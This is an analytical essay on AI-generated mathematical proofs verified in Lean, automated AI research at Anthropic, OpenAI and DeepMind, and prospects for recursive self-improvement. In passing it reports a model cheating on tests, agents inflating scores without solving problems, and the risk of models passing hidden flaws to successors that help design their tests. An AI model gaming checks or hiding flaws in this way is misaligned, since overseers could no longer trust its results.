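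On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many, but not all, came with Lean proofs, and The Next Web reported OpenAI's warning that results without one could contain errors. The number of manuscripts therefore doesn't show how many of the results are correct.

The table shows the status of four later or particularly prominent claims. Three of the entries rely on Bauschard (2026), *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, and Linford (2026), *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*.

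| Claim | Made by | State of checking in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying two n × n matrices takes at most about n^2.25 operations, compared with n^2.37 before | OpenAI, October | Independent mathematicians wrote up the argument and extended it |
| VP ≠ VNP: some polynomials that are easy to describe take impractically many operations to compute | Anthropic and OpenAI, in rival proofs five hours apart | No mathematician had checked Anthropic's Lean version by 24 November |
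| Six papers, including one on factoring whole numbers | Google's Cogentic, a team of AI agents | No outside expert had checked any by 28 November |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, working with Claude | Several groups had checked the Lean proof, and no one fully understood it |

In his weekly round-up, thezvi lists VP ≠ VNP as something Anthropic "proves". That was premature. A Lean file justifies much more confidence than an ordinary manuscript, but someone still has to check that it defines VP and VNP properly.

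### What people have checked in the Riemann proof

The zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex numbers s. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only where the real part of s is ½. If he was right, mathematicians could say a great deal about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Alpöge released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines on 20 November 2026. No one could read that much code, so it mattered a great deal that the Riemann hypothesis was translated into Lean correctly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that had already added the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib. The statement includes one condition that doesn't appear in textbooks, that s is not 1. The zeta function is infinite there, but every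 function in Lean needs a value everywhere, and the condition stops the arbitrary value at 1 from affecting the hypothesis.

A day after the release, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, did his own checks, described in unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Together, these checks ruled out most of the ways such a file could mislead people.

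| What could have gone wrong | How they checked |
|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement isn't the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The files contain errors or unfinished parts | Dozens of people compiled them and got the same proof |
| The files prove some other statement | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms behind the five main theorems |
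| The kernel has a bug | Several checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof |
| Code in the files interferes with the check | The checkers read an exported copy of the proof, which can't run any code |

Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. These checks are much stricter than the tests that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on. They suggest that a checker can be secure enough to trust even when a capable model has a strong incentive to fool it, but only after people have spent years building it and thought hard about how it might fail.

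The communities' certificate covers the original hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Broader versions for other families remain open.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter proofs of the same results, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the 76,000-line proof the next day and found no errors. So more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. A proof checker makes this kind of trimming safe because it immediately detects any cut that breaks the argument.

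People now mostly disagree about things other than whether the formal proof is correct:

1. **Understanding.** Rubinstein's explanation of the ideas runs to 265 pages and still leaves out several intermediate proofs. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields Medallist, was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports doubts about how useful such proofs are if they can't teach anyone anything.
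2. **Length.** Alpöge said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. Landymore puts it at 60,000. This affected people's trust in him, but not the Lean files.
3. **The prize.** The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof, but its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules dated from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the institute had not decided what to do.
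4. **Priority.** Another mathematician, who had worked on the problem for over a decade, released a separate claimed proof at about the same time. It is under 1,000 pages long, and unless someone translates it into Lean, experts will have to check it by reading it.

### Practice or human mathematics

These results are much more impressive than an Olympiad medal, but it is much harder to tell what produced them. DeepMind published how it trained AlphaProof, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published little about training the models behind the 2026 results. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge didn't say in his announcement which version of Claude he had used.

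Lean can check a finished proof or supply the reward during training, and only the second use resembles the way AlphaZero learned. A model that had never trained on Lean rewards could still write a Lean proof, so the published Lean files don't show whether the companies used such rewards. They may well have, since AlphaProof had shown that the rewards work.

The public evidence points at least as much to human mathematics. Pachocki linked OpenAI's advances in mathematics to a better base model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement about a simpler number system. Stepanov's proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had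 to be. Anthropic likewise describes its August result as extending mathematicians' ideas. OpenAI's competitors on Navier–Stokes built on a programme that two other people had started.

Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and they still discover new things. If Alpöge's account is right, Claude contributed steps that no person had found, some of them in areas where he admits he isn't an expert. Human writing then didn't limit what the model could prove, which supports Silver and Sutton's claim that systems can go beyond their human examples. But this doesn't support starting without those examples, because a system that had never seen human mathematics would have had to come up with the zeta function, or some equivalent, and a reason to care about it.

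Claude's attempt failed in August, and the proof came in November. The amount of mathematics written by people hardly changed in that time, so something else must have made the difference. It could have been a better model, more computation, a better choice of approach by Alpöge, or luck. This counts against the view that progress depends on a growing supply of human text, but it is very weak evidence for self-play.

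A company could distinguish between these explanations by training one copy of a base model with Lean rewards and another without, then giving both the same open problems and the same amount of computation. Companies have probably run something like this internally, and publishing the results would help more than proving many more theorems.

### From proofs to other fields

AlphaProof is good evidence that AlphaZero's learning method can work in a field far larger than Go, if people provide a starting model and a supply of problems. The obvious next candidates are fields where people can define success exactly. Lean can also check software, as its developers originally intended, and engineers use similar methods to check chip designs.

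Even in software verification, the statement being proved remains a weak point. If a developer asks for a sorting program and requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Mathematicians had vetted Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone claimed to have proved it. Most companies, however, have never written down exactly what their software should do, and would find parts of it very hard to specify.

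A proof also can't establish facts about the world. An engineer could prove that a bridge will hold under certain assumptions about the steel, the wind and the traffic, but someone has to check those assumptions by measurement. A doctor could in principle get a proof that a dose is safe according to a model of the body, but the proof would be only as reliable as the model.

Success in mathematics shows little about whether practice can work in teaching, diplomacy or most of medicine, because it depends on a checker that those fields don't have. A model that has learned to notice gaps in a proof may also notice gaps in a legal argument, but the mixed results of Absolute Zero and R1-Zero suggest that this kind of transfer is unreliable.

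Neither Lean nor any other existing checker can score whether a question is worth asking, whether a definition will prove useful, or whether an explanation helps people understand. People chose most of the problems that AI systems solved in 2026, and had often spent decades working out why those problems mattered. To learn to choose good problems, AI systems will probably have to rely on human mathematicians' judgement or on seeing which results later turn out to be useful, which can take years.

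## How much of AI research resembles a game

An intelligence explosion would require AI systems to get better at AI research as a whole, which mixes tasks that a program can score in seconds with decisions that nobody can score for years. Suppose a researcher suspects that language models waste computation on the early parts of long texts. She first has to decide whether the question is worth her time, then design an experiment on a small model. She adjusts the training settings until the modified model learns well, and an engineer makes the code fast enough to use. Finally, the team judges whether the saving matters enough to build the change into the next big model.

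A game of Go has an exact score, and one training game took AlphaGo Zero about 80 seconds. The game is also the same in training as in a match, so success in training predicts success in matches. The five parts of the researcher's project differ on all three points.

| Part of the work | Is there a score? | Cost of one trial | Do small trials predict large ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up code | Yes, the running time, plus tests that the output is still right | Seconds to hours on a few chips | Usually, but running on thousands of chips causes delays of its own |
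| Tuning a training recipe | Yes, the loss on unseen text or a benchmark score | Hours for a small model, months for a large one | Partly |
| Designing an experiment | Only after someone has fixed the goal | The cost of running the experiment | Sometimes |
| Choosing a question | No | Weeks to years of work | Nobody knows in advance |
| Judging whether a result matters | Only later, when others use it or don't | Months to years | This is often what the team is trying to judge |

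### Speeding up code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an exercise the company gives each new Claude model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness tests. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

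Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is and is not direct evidence about real training runs. Comparing the models with each other and with people is more informative because they all started from the same code. Although Anthropic was testing its own product, it isn't surprising that AI passed human performance here first, because the task is about as close to Go as research gets.

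Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, presented in May 2025, works similarly on problems of practical value. A person supplies a working program and a function that scores it, and a Gemini model proposes changes, building on the best versions so far. AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres that recovered 0.7% of their computing capacity. It also made an important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%.

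A large speedup to one piece of training can save little time overall. Running the piece 23% faster cuts its time by about 19%, so if that saving was 1% of total training time, the piece took only about 5% of the total. Making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that 5%.

Neither exercise trained the model that proposed the changes, so Claude's and Gemini's parameters stayed the same, and these systems resemble AlphaZero's search more than its learning. A company could complete the cycle of search and learning by training the next model on the solutions, which AlphaEvolve's developers suggested as a next step.

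### Tuning a training recipe

Before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind used a statistical procedure to tune the program's settings automatically, scoring each combination by how many games it won. Yutian Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that the tuned program won 66.5% of its games against the untuned one, a gain of about 120 Elo points.

Language models have a score too, but each trial is much more expensive. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million if a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. An experiment a thousandth of that size costs $140,000. Running one for every game AlphaGo Zero played in three days would cost about $680 billion, so nobody can tune a training recipe by brute force near full scale.

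Researchers therefore experiment on small models and extrapolate, and the extrapolation can be badly wrong even when the score for every small run is accurate. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, concluded from a series of small runs that a developer with 100 times more computation should make the network about 29 times bigger and use only 3.5 times more text. Two years later, Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found that the network and the text should each grow tenfold. They attributed the difference mostly to a setting that Kaplan's team had not adjusted to the length of each run. When they trained a network a quarter the size of DeepMind's largest on more than four times as much text, using the same total computation, the smaller network did better on most tests.

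Anthropic tested automated recipe tuning in August 2026, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents had to change the later stage of a model's training to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the original model and a perfect result. On deception, Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

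The agents improved the target benchmarks for all ten problems without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen, and on Petri, a program that simulates long conversations meant to bring out bad behaviour. These checks matter because a system that tries many variations against one benchmark will find some that work only on that benchmark. Repeated testing may also explain much of the agents' lead over people, since many rounds of refinement will often make a mediocre idea outperform an unrefined better one.

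The methods still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, according to the Anthropic paper (the announcement gives a figure of up to 4.7 times). That is encouraging, but the increase is small compared with the difference in size between the model used in a cheap experiment and a company's largest model.

### Designing experiments

In April 2026 Anthropic gave agents more freedom. They had to find a way for a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) presents the study as a way to help safety research keep up with the models. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, ran the tests and shared findings with one another. Their score was

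share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 90%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a result of about 67%, and recovering 97% would mean about 89%. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computation.

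The agents had more time, since two people working a normal week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. But the agents cost only about $22 an hour, and a company can run many more of them. The more serious limits are that people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and that the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. So the agents could design experiments very well once somebody had turned the question into something like a game, but even then they were partly raising the score without solving the problem it was meant to measure.

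Anthropic also tried to measure judgement in the middle of a project, where nobody has written a scoring rule. It collected 129 moments when its researchers had taken a detour while working with Claude. Various Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, decided whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

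Anthropic had picked moments when the person chose badly. On another 127 moments when the person had chosen well, judges preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both kinds of moment were equally common, a model that won 64% of the first kind and 20% of the second would win 42% overall. Claude, as the judge, also knew where the person's step had led but had to guess where the model's step would have led, because nobody had carried it out. AlphaZero's search, by contrast, could take a move back and try the other one.

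### Choosing questions and judging results

Anthropic says that Claude can already match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI says people still direct this work and set the research priorities.

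In principle, an AI company can both choose and judge research ideas by measuring whether they make the next model better. But a company trains only a few large models a year, and each includes many changes, so a researcher who proposed one of them learns little about its value from the final benchmark scores. The same problem arises in Go when crediting one move out of two hundred with the result of a game, but AlphaGo Zero could play millions more games to resolve it.

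Developers could instead train a judge on the history of the field, by showing it old papers and whether other researchers later used them. This would again rely on human data, and it would teach the judge what became popular, which isn't always what was right. AI systems are already good at catching errors, which is one part of reviewing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, cited earlier as thezvi, mentions a comparison in which AI reviewers caught major errors in papers more often than human reviewers did, over 50% against 27%. He warns that this doesn't make their findings more useful. Noticing that a result is wrong is also a different skill from noticing that a correct result is unimportant.

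Anthropic responds that major new ideas in AI come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which Claude now does well. It also thinks "research taste" may be an ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. Both points are plausible. But by the company's own account, its staff now have many more ideas and prototypes than they can pursue, and the choice between them matters more when experiments are easy to run.

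### How much faster research has become

If agents are this good at the scored parts of AI research, the research as a whole should be moving faster. Estimates of how much faster vary widely, mostly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Speed-up | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 against 2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
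| Median guess of 130 research staff about their own output, March 2026 | About 4 times | Anthropic's employees |
| Anthropic's public statement on its research, August 2026 | Less than 2 times | Anthropic |
| Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |

Anthropic calls the first figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code, not their value. Anthropic also expects that the true gain was somewhat lower than the second figure. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because few people took it and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

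Writing eight times as much code may speed up research by much less than eight times. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work, and the other work grows in proportion to the code. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend all her time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, with twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, has analysed the eightfold figure with models of this kind. On these assumptions, eight times as much code means either that the other work has also sped up or that people are writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Anthropic confirms that some of the code is work people wouldn't have bothered with before, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

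The August statement was that AI made research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less confident. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two, which the company thought more likely too high than too low, but that it also called exceeding two plausible. METR calculated from one of the figures in the private version that the speed-up was 1.97. In September Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building their own successors.)

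On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in an amended document for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report that translates the passage, adds that Anthropic based this on internal measurements and on what it expects of its next models. Anthropic did not think that any existing model had met the definition, and it admitted that it had been slow to notice large increases in its research speed in the past.

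A share-offering document is partly an advertisement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original October version as making self-improvement the core of the business plan. But a company can be sued for misleading investors, and this passage was in the list of risks. The admission seems to me the more telling part. A Go program's developers could track its progress by its rating, whereas one of the leading AI companies was unsure how fast it was moving until some time after its speed had changed.

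The best outside estimate came three days later. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details behind the 1.9 in the table. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. If so, AI accounts for 0.7 of the extra 0.9. The pace without AI would then have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by roughly 1.6.

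That would fit an eightfold speed-up of a little over 40% of the work, with no change in the rest. Many other combinations would also fit, but this one shows that spectacular results on scored tasks can coexist with a modest overall gain.

METR's estimate covers only improvement on well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks can score, so it can't show whether models are improving as fast at other tasks. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning behind it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that its staff found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details would help other companies go faster. He agreed with many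 of METR's conclusions, one of which, in his summary, is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

### Whether the gains build on themselves

Doubling the speed of AI research falls far short of an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each generation of models to shorten the work on the next, even though later improvements tend to be harder to find.

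Suppose the first generation takes six months, each generation makes AI 1.5 times better at speeding up research, and each new generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the last. If AI speeds up all of the work, each generation takes 1.3/1.5, or 87%, as long as the one before. An endless series of generations would then take only 45 months in total, which would be an idealized intelligence explosion. Now suppose AI speeds up only four-fifths of the work, and the other fifth takes as long as before. If AI makes the four-fifths s times faster, research as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s) times faster, which is known in computing as Amdahl's law.

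| Generation | Months, if all the work speeds up | Months, if four-fifths of it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 6.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 14.0 |

I made up the inputs, and different ones would give different dates. But if a fifth of the work doesn't speed up, that is enough to turn an explosion into a brief acceleration followed by a slowdown. That fifth could consist of choosing questions, waiting for large training runs, or having people check AI systems' work. Anthropic says that human review of code has already become a bottleneck. The fifth could also shrink if models acquire better judgement or a company buys more chips, and then the first column would be the better guide.

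The most important number for this argument is the share of research at a real company that is hard to speed up. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the various bottlenecks. So at least a rough estimate of that share probably exists, but it isn't public.

### Where the comparison with AlphaZero fails

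AlphaZero is a reasonable precedent for what is happening in the scored parts of AI research. With a fixed goal, an exact test and attempts that were easy to repeat, it went from mediocre to far better than people in a short time, and Claude did something comparable on the training-code task. But AlphaZero is a poor precedent for self-improvement, even if AI research does speed up enormously.

The first reason is that AlphaZero didn't improve its own method. Its play got better, but the network size, search formula and training rule stayed as DeepMind had set them. Its play improved quickly at first and then levelled off. In chess, it overtook Stockfish after four hours and gained little in the remaining five. DiscoRL, the DeepMind system that finds new learning algorithms, is a closer precedent, though much less famous.

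AlphaZero also began without human knowledge, while the agents in all these studies had been trained on a vast amount of human code and much of the research literature. If they automate AI research, better training recipes could let the next model learn more from the same text. That would refute the data-exhaustion objection, but it wouldn't show that a system could have started without human knowledge.

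Finally, a mistake that loses games of Go doesn't last long. But a model that helps build its successor may pass on a flaw that no benchmark detects, and the successor may then help design the tests for the next model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic lists this among its risks to investors and says such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate".
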